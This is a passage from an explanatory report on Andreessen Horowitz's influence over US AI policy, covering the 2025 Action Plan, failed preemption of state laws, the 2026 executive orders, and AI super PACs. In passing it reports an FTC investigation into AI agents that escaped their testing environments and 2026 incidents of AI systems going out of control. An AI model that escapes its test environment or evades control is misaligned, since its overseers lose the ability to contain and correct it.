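| Regulate how people use AI, not how companies develop it | No licensing or mandatory testing; agencies should remove rules that hinder AI. The government should still evaluate frontier models for national security risks |
| Protect open-source models | Encourage open models and their use by companies and researchers |
| Help startups compete | Improve startups' and academics' access to computing power |
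| One national rule for AI development | No federal override of state laws; agencies should consider a state's AI rules when awarding some funds |

The plan departed from the firm's position in a few places. It described the inner workings of frontier models as poorly understood, which contradicted the firm's 2023 "black box" claim, and called for research to explain and control them. It also recommended screening synthetic DNA orders to stop people from using AI to make biological weapons. The firm's partners were pleased overall. getAbstract's summary of their August podcast records one complaint, that the plan did too little to involve universities.

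Federal policy came to match what Andreessen Horowitz wanted, but that alone doesn't show that the firm caused the change. The best evidence of its influence is that Sriram Krishnan, one of its general partners for four years, was a senior White House adviser on AI. Goldman (2025), in *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan*, reported that Krishnan and David Sacks produced the plan.

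Dean Ball, the policy writer who had criticized SB 1047, gives a different account in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*. He worked in the White House science office and says he "held the pen" for most of the process, which means he decided which agencies' edits to accept. Ball says he did most of the research before he joined the government, and that the plan was about three-quarters finished by late April. He also drew on some of the more than 10,000 public comments, in particular detailed ones about power for data centers.

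Both accounts can be true, because senior advisers can direct a document that someone else writes. But if Ball brought most of the ideas with him, a16z mattered mainly because people who shared its views hired or supervised an author who already held them. Masnick says, without giving evidence, that Silicon Valley figures placed Ball in the White House.

### What the firm's access added

a16z had extraordinary access after the election. Andreessen said in December 2024 that he was spending about half his time at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, helping with hiring and policy. He later joined the president's council of science advisers. Scott Kupor, a managing partner at a16z for more than 16 years, became head of the federal personnel office, and a former a16z engineering fellow was acting chief AI officer at the health department. The Revolving Door Project lists these connections as proof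 of how deeply Andreessen's allies are entrenched. Kupor's job gave him no obvious authority over AI rules, however, and Krishnan's did.

Even with that access, the firm's partners seemed unsure they would get their way. Fortune reported that in December 2024 Casado was only "cautiously optimistic" about federal policy. One reason for doubt was that Elon Musk, then Trump's closest ally in technology, had supported SB 1047.

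In February 2026, more than a year after the revocation and about seven months after the plan, Bloomberg Law reported that White House officials routinely called McCune first. The report is good evidence of influence over later decisions, including the December 2025 order against state AI laws. It is weaker evidence of influence over the original turn, since officials may have started calling him because they already agreed with him.

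Rivalry with China probably did more than the firm to cause the turn. *The State of American AI Policy* (Casado, Midha and Torenberg, 2025) names China's rapid progress as one cause of the change in the debate. The firm had reason to credit its own campaign, which makes this more believable. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones on the day Trump revoked Biden's order, too late to explain the revocation but before Vance's speech and the plan.

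Sacks was another cause, and his opposition to regulation did not depend on a16z. He was a venture capitalist with his own firm and held a fundraiser for Trump in 2024. In *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy* (McCune and Perault), McCune credited the administration's progress to Trump, Sacks, the science adviser Michael Kratsios and "Sriram, our former colleague".

Trump's victory made the change possible, and a16z was one of many donors who backed him. After that, the firm's most plausible contribution was staffing the new administration with people who shared its views and keeping open-source models and startups on their agenda. Without a16z, Washington would still have turned toward acceleration in 2025, but it might have been less enthusiastic about open models and more willing to accept light federal rules that larger companies could tolerate.

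### The return of federal oversight in 2026

The turn lasted a little over a year. In spring 2026, the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos worried officials. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 120 companies access to the model instead of 50, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Trump was due to sign an order on May 21 on testing such models, but he called off the signing, saying he did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

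Trump's refusal to sign the order on May 21 reportedly followed calls from Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). It is unclear whether a16z was among the callers, or how much the calls achieved. The law firm Taft says the final version cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30 (*President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). But the text was nearly identical to a draft leaked on May 22 (Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*). If that was the draft Trump had refused to sign, the calls achieved little beyond a 12-day delay.

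Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2. Under it, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have hacking abilities serious enough to be covered. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and one clause rules out using the order to create mandatory licensing, so on paper a16z had kept the point it cared about most.

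In practice the government went further within days. Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, "effectively creating a licensing regime", according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Anthropic took down Mythos and its public model, Fable, though Fable models were back on sale by the end of the year. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Biden's order had never stopped a release. Ball, who had left the White House the previous summer, wrote in a passage quoted by Techdirt that companies were now subject to a licensing system whose requirements nobody knew, including the administration.

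Sacks had by then stepped back from daily work on AI, and Krishnan was about to leave. This may have weakened the firm's position, which would suggest that its influence had depended on a few people. But the models had also become much more dangerous, and officials who had dismissed hypothetical risks now faced the kind of specific risk that Lieu had asked to see two years earlier.

McCune had warned earlier in 2026 that the ten largest labs could write safety tests, have a regulator approve them and so keep startups out. At the end of June, Masnick found no public sign that Andreessen or Horowitz regretted backing Trump. In July, after its allies had lost control of federal policy, the firm still signed a letter defending open-source AI, alongside Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, according to Techmeme's *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, a16z, and others sign a letter defending open-source AI*.

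In October Trump named four officials to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and the public. One was Kupor, and another was the Federal Trade Commission's chairman, who was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had escaped their testing environments. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Force had no budget or legal powers, and that a safety accord several companies had recently signed with Trump carried no penalties. Formal federal oversight was still mostly voluntary, as a16z wanted, but companies now knew that the government might block a release anyway.

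## Why the attempts to block state AI laws failed in Congress

a16z wanted a federal law that would override state rules on AI development, which lawyers call preemption. Trump could drop Biden's AI policies by himself, but only Congress could pass such a law. Republicans controlled both chambers and David Sacks backed preemption, but Congress left it out of the budget bill in July 2025 and the defense bill in December.

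### Whether the country needs one rule

AI companies usually sell the same model in every state, so one strict state can in effect set the rules for the whole country. In a16z's *Beyond Preemption*, a podcast episode with a written introduction, the firm warns that AI could "splinter and stall through 50 competing regulatory regimes". It takes the Telecommunications Act of 1996 as its precedent. State regulators had tended to protect local phone monopolies, so Congress limited the states' powers in order to let newcomers compete. The firm thinks preempting state AI laws would help small companies in the same way, since startups can more easily afford to comply with one set of rules than with 50.

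Opponents of preemption can also cite the 1996 act, because it replaced state rules with federal ones. Blair Levin, who worked on the act at the Federal Communications Commission, said on the podcast that the agency had to write 110 sets of rules. The 2025 proposals offered no federal rules to replace the state laws they would block. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that a ban on state laws would leave "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop". Even Jay Obernolte, who championed preemption in the House, had said in February 2025 that "we can't preempt something with nothing".

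Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, added that companies asking for federal rules often help to block them. California passed a data privacy law in 2018 despite warnings about a patchwork of state laws, and six years later Congress had still not passed a national one. If Congress is that slow on AI, a temporary ban on state AI laws could leave AI without specific rules for most of a decade.

Supporters of preemption also overstated how far state laws conflict. *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, describes asking them for an example of two state laws that a company could not obey at once. Neil Chilson of the libertarian Abundance Institute pointed to 57 different definitions of AI in state legislation, but gave no example of a contradiction. Companies can usually follow the strictest rule everywhere, though doing so costs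 money and is harder on small companies.

### The moratorium and the 99 to 1 vote

In May 2025 the House passed Trump's budget bill by a single vote. The bill included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, which Republicans had added with little public discussion. The House vote is poor evidence of support for the moratorium. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill and later said she had not known the provision was in it.

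Republicans chose a budget bill because it needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. But the Byrd Rule bars provisions that have little to do with the budget, so Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, turned the moratorium into a condition on federal money. He added $500 million to BEAD, a program that pays for internet access in underserved areas. A state that took any of the new money would have to stop enforcing its AI laws, or risk losing its share of the program's existing $42.5 billion. To the surprise of people on both sides, the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that this satisfied the Byrd Rule.

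Cruz's condition put the most pressure on the wrong states for a16z's purposes. Montana and New York were due similar sums from BEAD, but the money equaled 22% of Montana's state budget and only 0.3% of New York's, according to Obsolete. California and New York, where legislators were writing frontier safety bills, could have turned down the new money and kept their laws. Rural Republican states would have found it much harder to refuse.

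This may help explain why so many Republicans objected. Seventeen Republican governors opposed the moratorium, as did 40 state attorneys general from both parties. The attorneys general warned that it would cancel laws against explicit deepfakes, scam calls and rent-setting algorithms. Child-safety groups feared losing laws that protect minors, and more than 140 civil society groups also opposed it. Populist conservatives such as Greene and Senator Josh Hawley distrusted the technology companies, while others, such as Florida Governor Ron DeSantis, defended states' right to make their own laws.

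These opponents wanted to keep laws on how people use AI, a kind of regulation a16z said it accepted. Few of them were mainly worried about frontier models. A moratorium limited to AI development would have threatened far fewer of those laws.

Cruz tried to win over Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, by shortening the moratorium to five years. They also agreed to exempt laws on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, and people's names, voices and likenesses. But even an exempted law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, concluded that the exemptions probably would not protect those laws. Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day and moved to strike the whole provision. Early on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

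The margin makes the opposition look larger than it was. Cruz voted to strike the moratorium once he had lost, and other supporters had no reason to defend an unpopular provision that was going to fail anyway. If all 47 senators in the Democratic caucus opposed it, they needed four Republicans to strike it. Five had raised objections in the days before the vote: Blackburn, Hawley, Rand Paul, Kevin Cramer and Rick Scott. With those five, the vote might have been about 52 to 48 if both sides had thought they could win.

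### How much of the moratorium was the firm's work

In early 2025, companies and trade groups told the White House what they wanted in its AI Action Plan. Obsolete compared their requests on state laws.

| Organization | Request |
|---|---|
| a16z | A federal law overriding state restrictions on model development |
| OpenAI | Preemption, with a voluntary national framework |
| Meta | Preemption of state laws that conflict with the administration's agenda |
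| Google | Preemption, with a national framework for frontier models |
| TechNet, a trade group | A moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models until national standards exist |
| Amazon | No explicit request, but a complaint about the patchwork of laws |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | No mention of preemption |

The moratorium went further than any of these requests. The closest was from TechNet, whose members include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic. The idea of a moratorium seems to go back to Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a think tank whose funders include Google and Amazon. He proposed a "learning period moratorium" in May 2024. Thierer was also a guest on the a16z podcast about the 1996 act.

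The best evidence for a16z's leading role comes from an unnamed technology lobbyist, who told Obsolete that the moratorium was a "fluke" that came from a16z and not from the largest companies. The lobbyist said those companies wanted the same thing but feared looking greedy. A political consultant working with opponents said instead that several technology companies facing state bills had coordinated the effort. Both said a16z was unusually aggressive, and the consultant said the same of Meta.

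By June 2025 larger companies were involved. The Financial Times reported that a lobbyist working for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta was pushing for the moratorium. American Edge, a group that Meta has backed with tens of millions of dollars, told Punchbowl News it was spending at least $1 million on advertisements. The public evidence shows that a16z asked for preemption early and lobbied hard for it, but not that the firm wrote the moratorium or that Republicans would have dropped the idea without a16z.

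The attempt may even have hurt the firm in the states. Pelosi and other national Democrats had helped defeat SB 1047, but the consultant said the moratorium made it harder for them to oppose any AI regulation. Supporters of New York's RAISE Act had feared that the state's two Democratic senators would press for a veto, but by the end of June neither had taken a position.

### The second defeat, over the defense bill

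In November 2025, Republican lawmakers were again circulating language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws, this time hoping to attach it to the annual defense bill (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Congress passes that bill every year, so members are reluctant to vote against it over one provision they dislike.

The defense bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, where Republicans had 53 seats. They would have needed at least seven Democrats and had no agreed federal standard to offer them. Many of the Republicans who had opposed the moratorium objected again. In early December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that the final bill would not include preemption. Neither chamber voted on including it, so there is no record of how many members would have supported it.

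The firm's position may have made a deal less likely. It rejected significant new duties for developers even though Microsoft and Amazon were ready to compromise. Democrats had little reason to support preemption without such duties. If Bloomberg Law's account of those talks is right, a16z had enough influence to resist a compromise but couldn't get the preemption it preferred through Congress.

### What the December 2025 order could do

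Trump signed an executive order on December 11, days after the second defeat. It required the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws in court. In a narrower version of Cruz's condition, it also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for BEAD money left over after they had paid for their internet networks. The Commerce Department had to list the laws it considered onerous, and other agencies had to consider whether they could use their own powers to override state rules.

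Bloomberg Law's report that a16z helped draft the order is plausible given the firm's access, but it relies on one unnamed source, and Sacks had wanted to override state laws anyway. An order was also much easier to obtain than a statute, because the firm had to persuade a president who already agreed with it, while the defense bill needed 60 votes in the Senate.

An executive order directs federal officials but cannot cancel a state law. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025) criticized news outlets for reporting that Trump had blocked states from passing AI laws. Officials could ask a court to strike down a state law, but they would need to show that it violated the Constitution or conflicted with an existing federal law. The funding condition could pressure states, though the government may attach conditions to grants only where Congress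 has allowed it.

The order could still have discouraged legislators who feared a lawsuit or needed the money. California officials had particular reason to worry because their state had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). But ABC News reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) that states were increasingly regulating AI by June 2026. Illinois had joined California and New York in passing a frontier safety law.

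### Colorado and the courts

Colorado is the best evidence that the order worked. Its 2024 AI Act aimed to prevent discrimination when companies use AI for important decisions such as hiring. Elon Musk's xAI sued in April 2026, and the Justice Department sued too. On May 14, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to consumers. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC complained that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

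The federal government was only partly responsible for the change in Colorado's law. Polis had doubts about the original act when he signed it, and legislators had postponed it in 2025, before Trump's order. xAI's lawsuit would also have put pressure on the state without federal help. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but Colorado has suspended enforcement because of the litigation, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). In any case, the original act regulated how companies use AI, a kind of regulation that a16z says states may impose.

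The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried another approach in July 2026, proposing a policy statement under which federal law would override a state law like Colorado's original act where the two conflicted. The reasoning, which the December order had suggested, was that if a state forces a developer to alter truthful answers, the developer may have to deceive consumers, which federal law forbids. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. Broadband Breakfast indicated that by late November neither the FTC's argument nor the task force had produced a court ruling.

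One court did rule on a state AI law, in a private case. xAI had asked a federal judge to block Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which create fake nude images of real people. The judge refused in September, finding that the balance of interests weighed "heavily in favor of the state", according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. xAI has appealed. It argued that the ban violated free speech, not that federal AI policy overrode it, and the judge also relied heavily on the company's delay of nearly three months before suing, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The ruling is therefore little help in predicting whether the task force would win a case against SB 53.

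### Leading the Future and the money on the other side

The super PAC Leading the Future was the electoral part of the same campaign. It launched in August 2025, weeks after the Senate vote, with more than $100 million pledged by backers including a16z, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Ron Conway. It favors light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. By the November 2026 elections, Andreessen and Horowitz had each given it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

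Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, who ran for Congress in New York City. It spent $8.2 million against him in the Democratic primary in June 2026, and he lost. But *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. It is hard to attribute Bores's defeat to the spending, since Public First, a rival network that favors stronger safeguards, spent about $15 million supporting him. The spending against him may still have discouraged other legislators from writing similar bills.

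Leading the Future then largely avoided competitive races. It reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, though it still had more than $20 million and may not have needed more. Some of its main backers were also losing interest. Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI staff objected, and Conway's spokesman said Conway regretted giving. Groups linked to Leading the Future also spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost in November.

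Hashim and Irwin argue that the founders of the super PAC Leading the Future underestimated how much opposing money its launch would attract. The strongest evidence for this claim is Public First, which launched months later to counter Leading the Future, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Both networks have separate arms for Democrats and Republicans. Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on the condition that it not spend the money on elections.

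Other causes became more important later in 2026. Hashim and Irwin also blame the year's incidents of AI systems going out of control, which increased public demand for regulation. Voters were also angry about data centers, and rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November. Newer safety groups such as Tomorrow Together, which announced $4 million in spending in October, might well have appeared without an opponent. Donors worried about AI had also been paying for policy work in Washington since at least 2022. Leading the Future probably caused safety donors to organize for elections sooner, but it explains less of the money that followed.

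### Preemption at a higher price

Congress had not enacted preemption by December 2026. Supporters kept proposing it, but they now offered federal duties for developers in return.

| Proposal | State laws overridden | Federal duties for developers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Most AI laws, for ten years | None | Senate rewrote it |
| Cruz–Blackburn version, June 2025 | Most AI laws in states taking new broadband money, for five years, with exemptions | None | Senate struck the moratorium, 99 to 1 |
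| Defense bill, late 2025 | Never settled | None agreed | Leaders left it out |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Laws on AI development, for three years | Safety frameworks and audits, with fines of up to $1 million a day | Sponsors moved its frontier rules into a separate bill |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | Federal rules in the same areas | Sponsors still revising it in November |

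Obernolte wrote the June draft with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would have left states free to regulate how people use AI, as a16z had proposed. It would also have replaced the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal requirements, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Those requirements included audits, which SB 1047 would have imposed and SB 53 left out. The draft was therefore much closer to what a16z wanted on state power than on developers' obligations.

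House Democrats still opposed the bill within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the existing minimum of state protection into a federal maximum. The narrower FRONTIER Act followed in July. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

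On November 19 Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which federal law would set a minimum and states could go further. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith 2026), so her version has a better chance of passing the House than the 2025 proposals would. Trump could veto it, as *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono 2026) points out, and that gives supporters of lighter rules some bargaining power. If her version became law, California could keep stricter rules for frontier developers, and a16z would face a new federal standard as well as the state ones.
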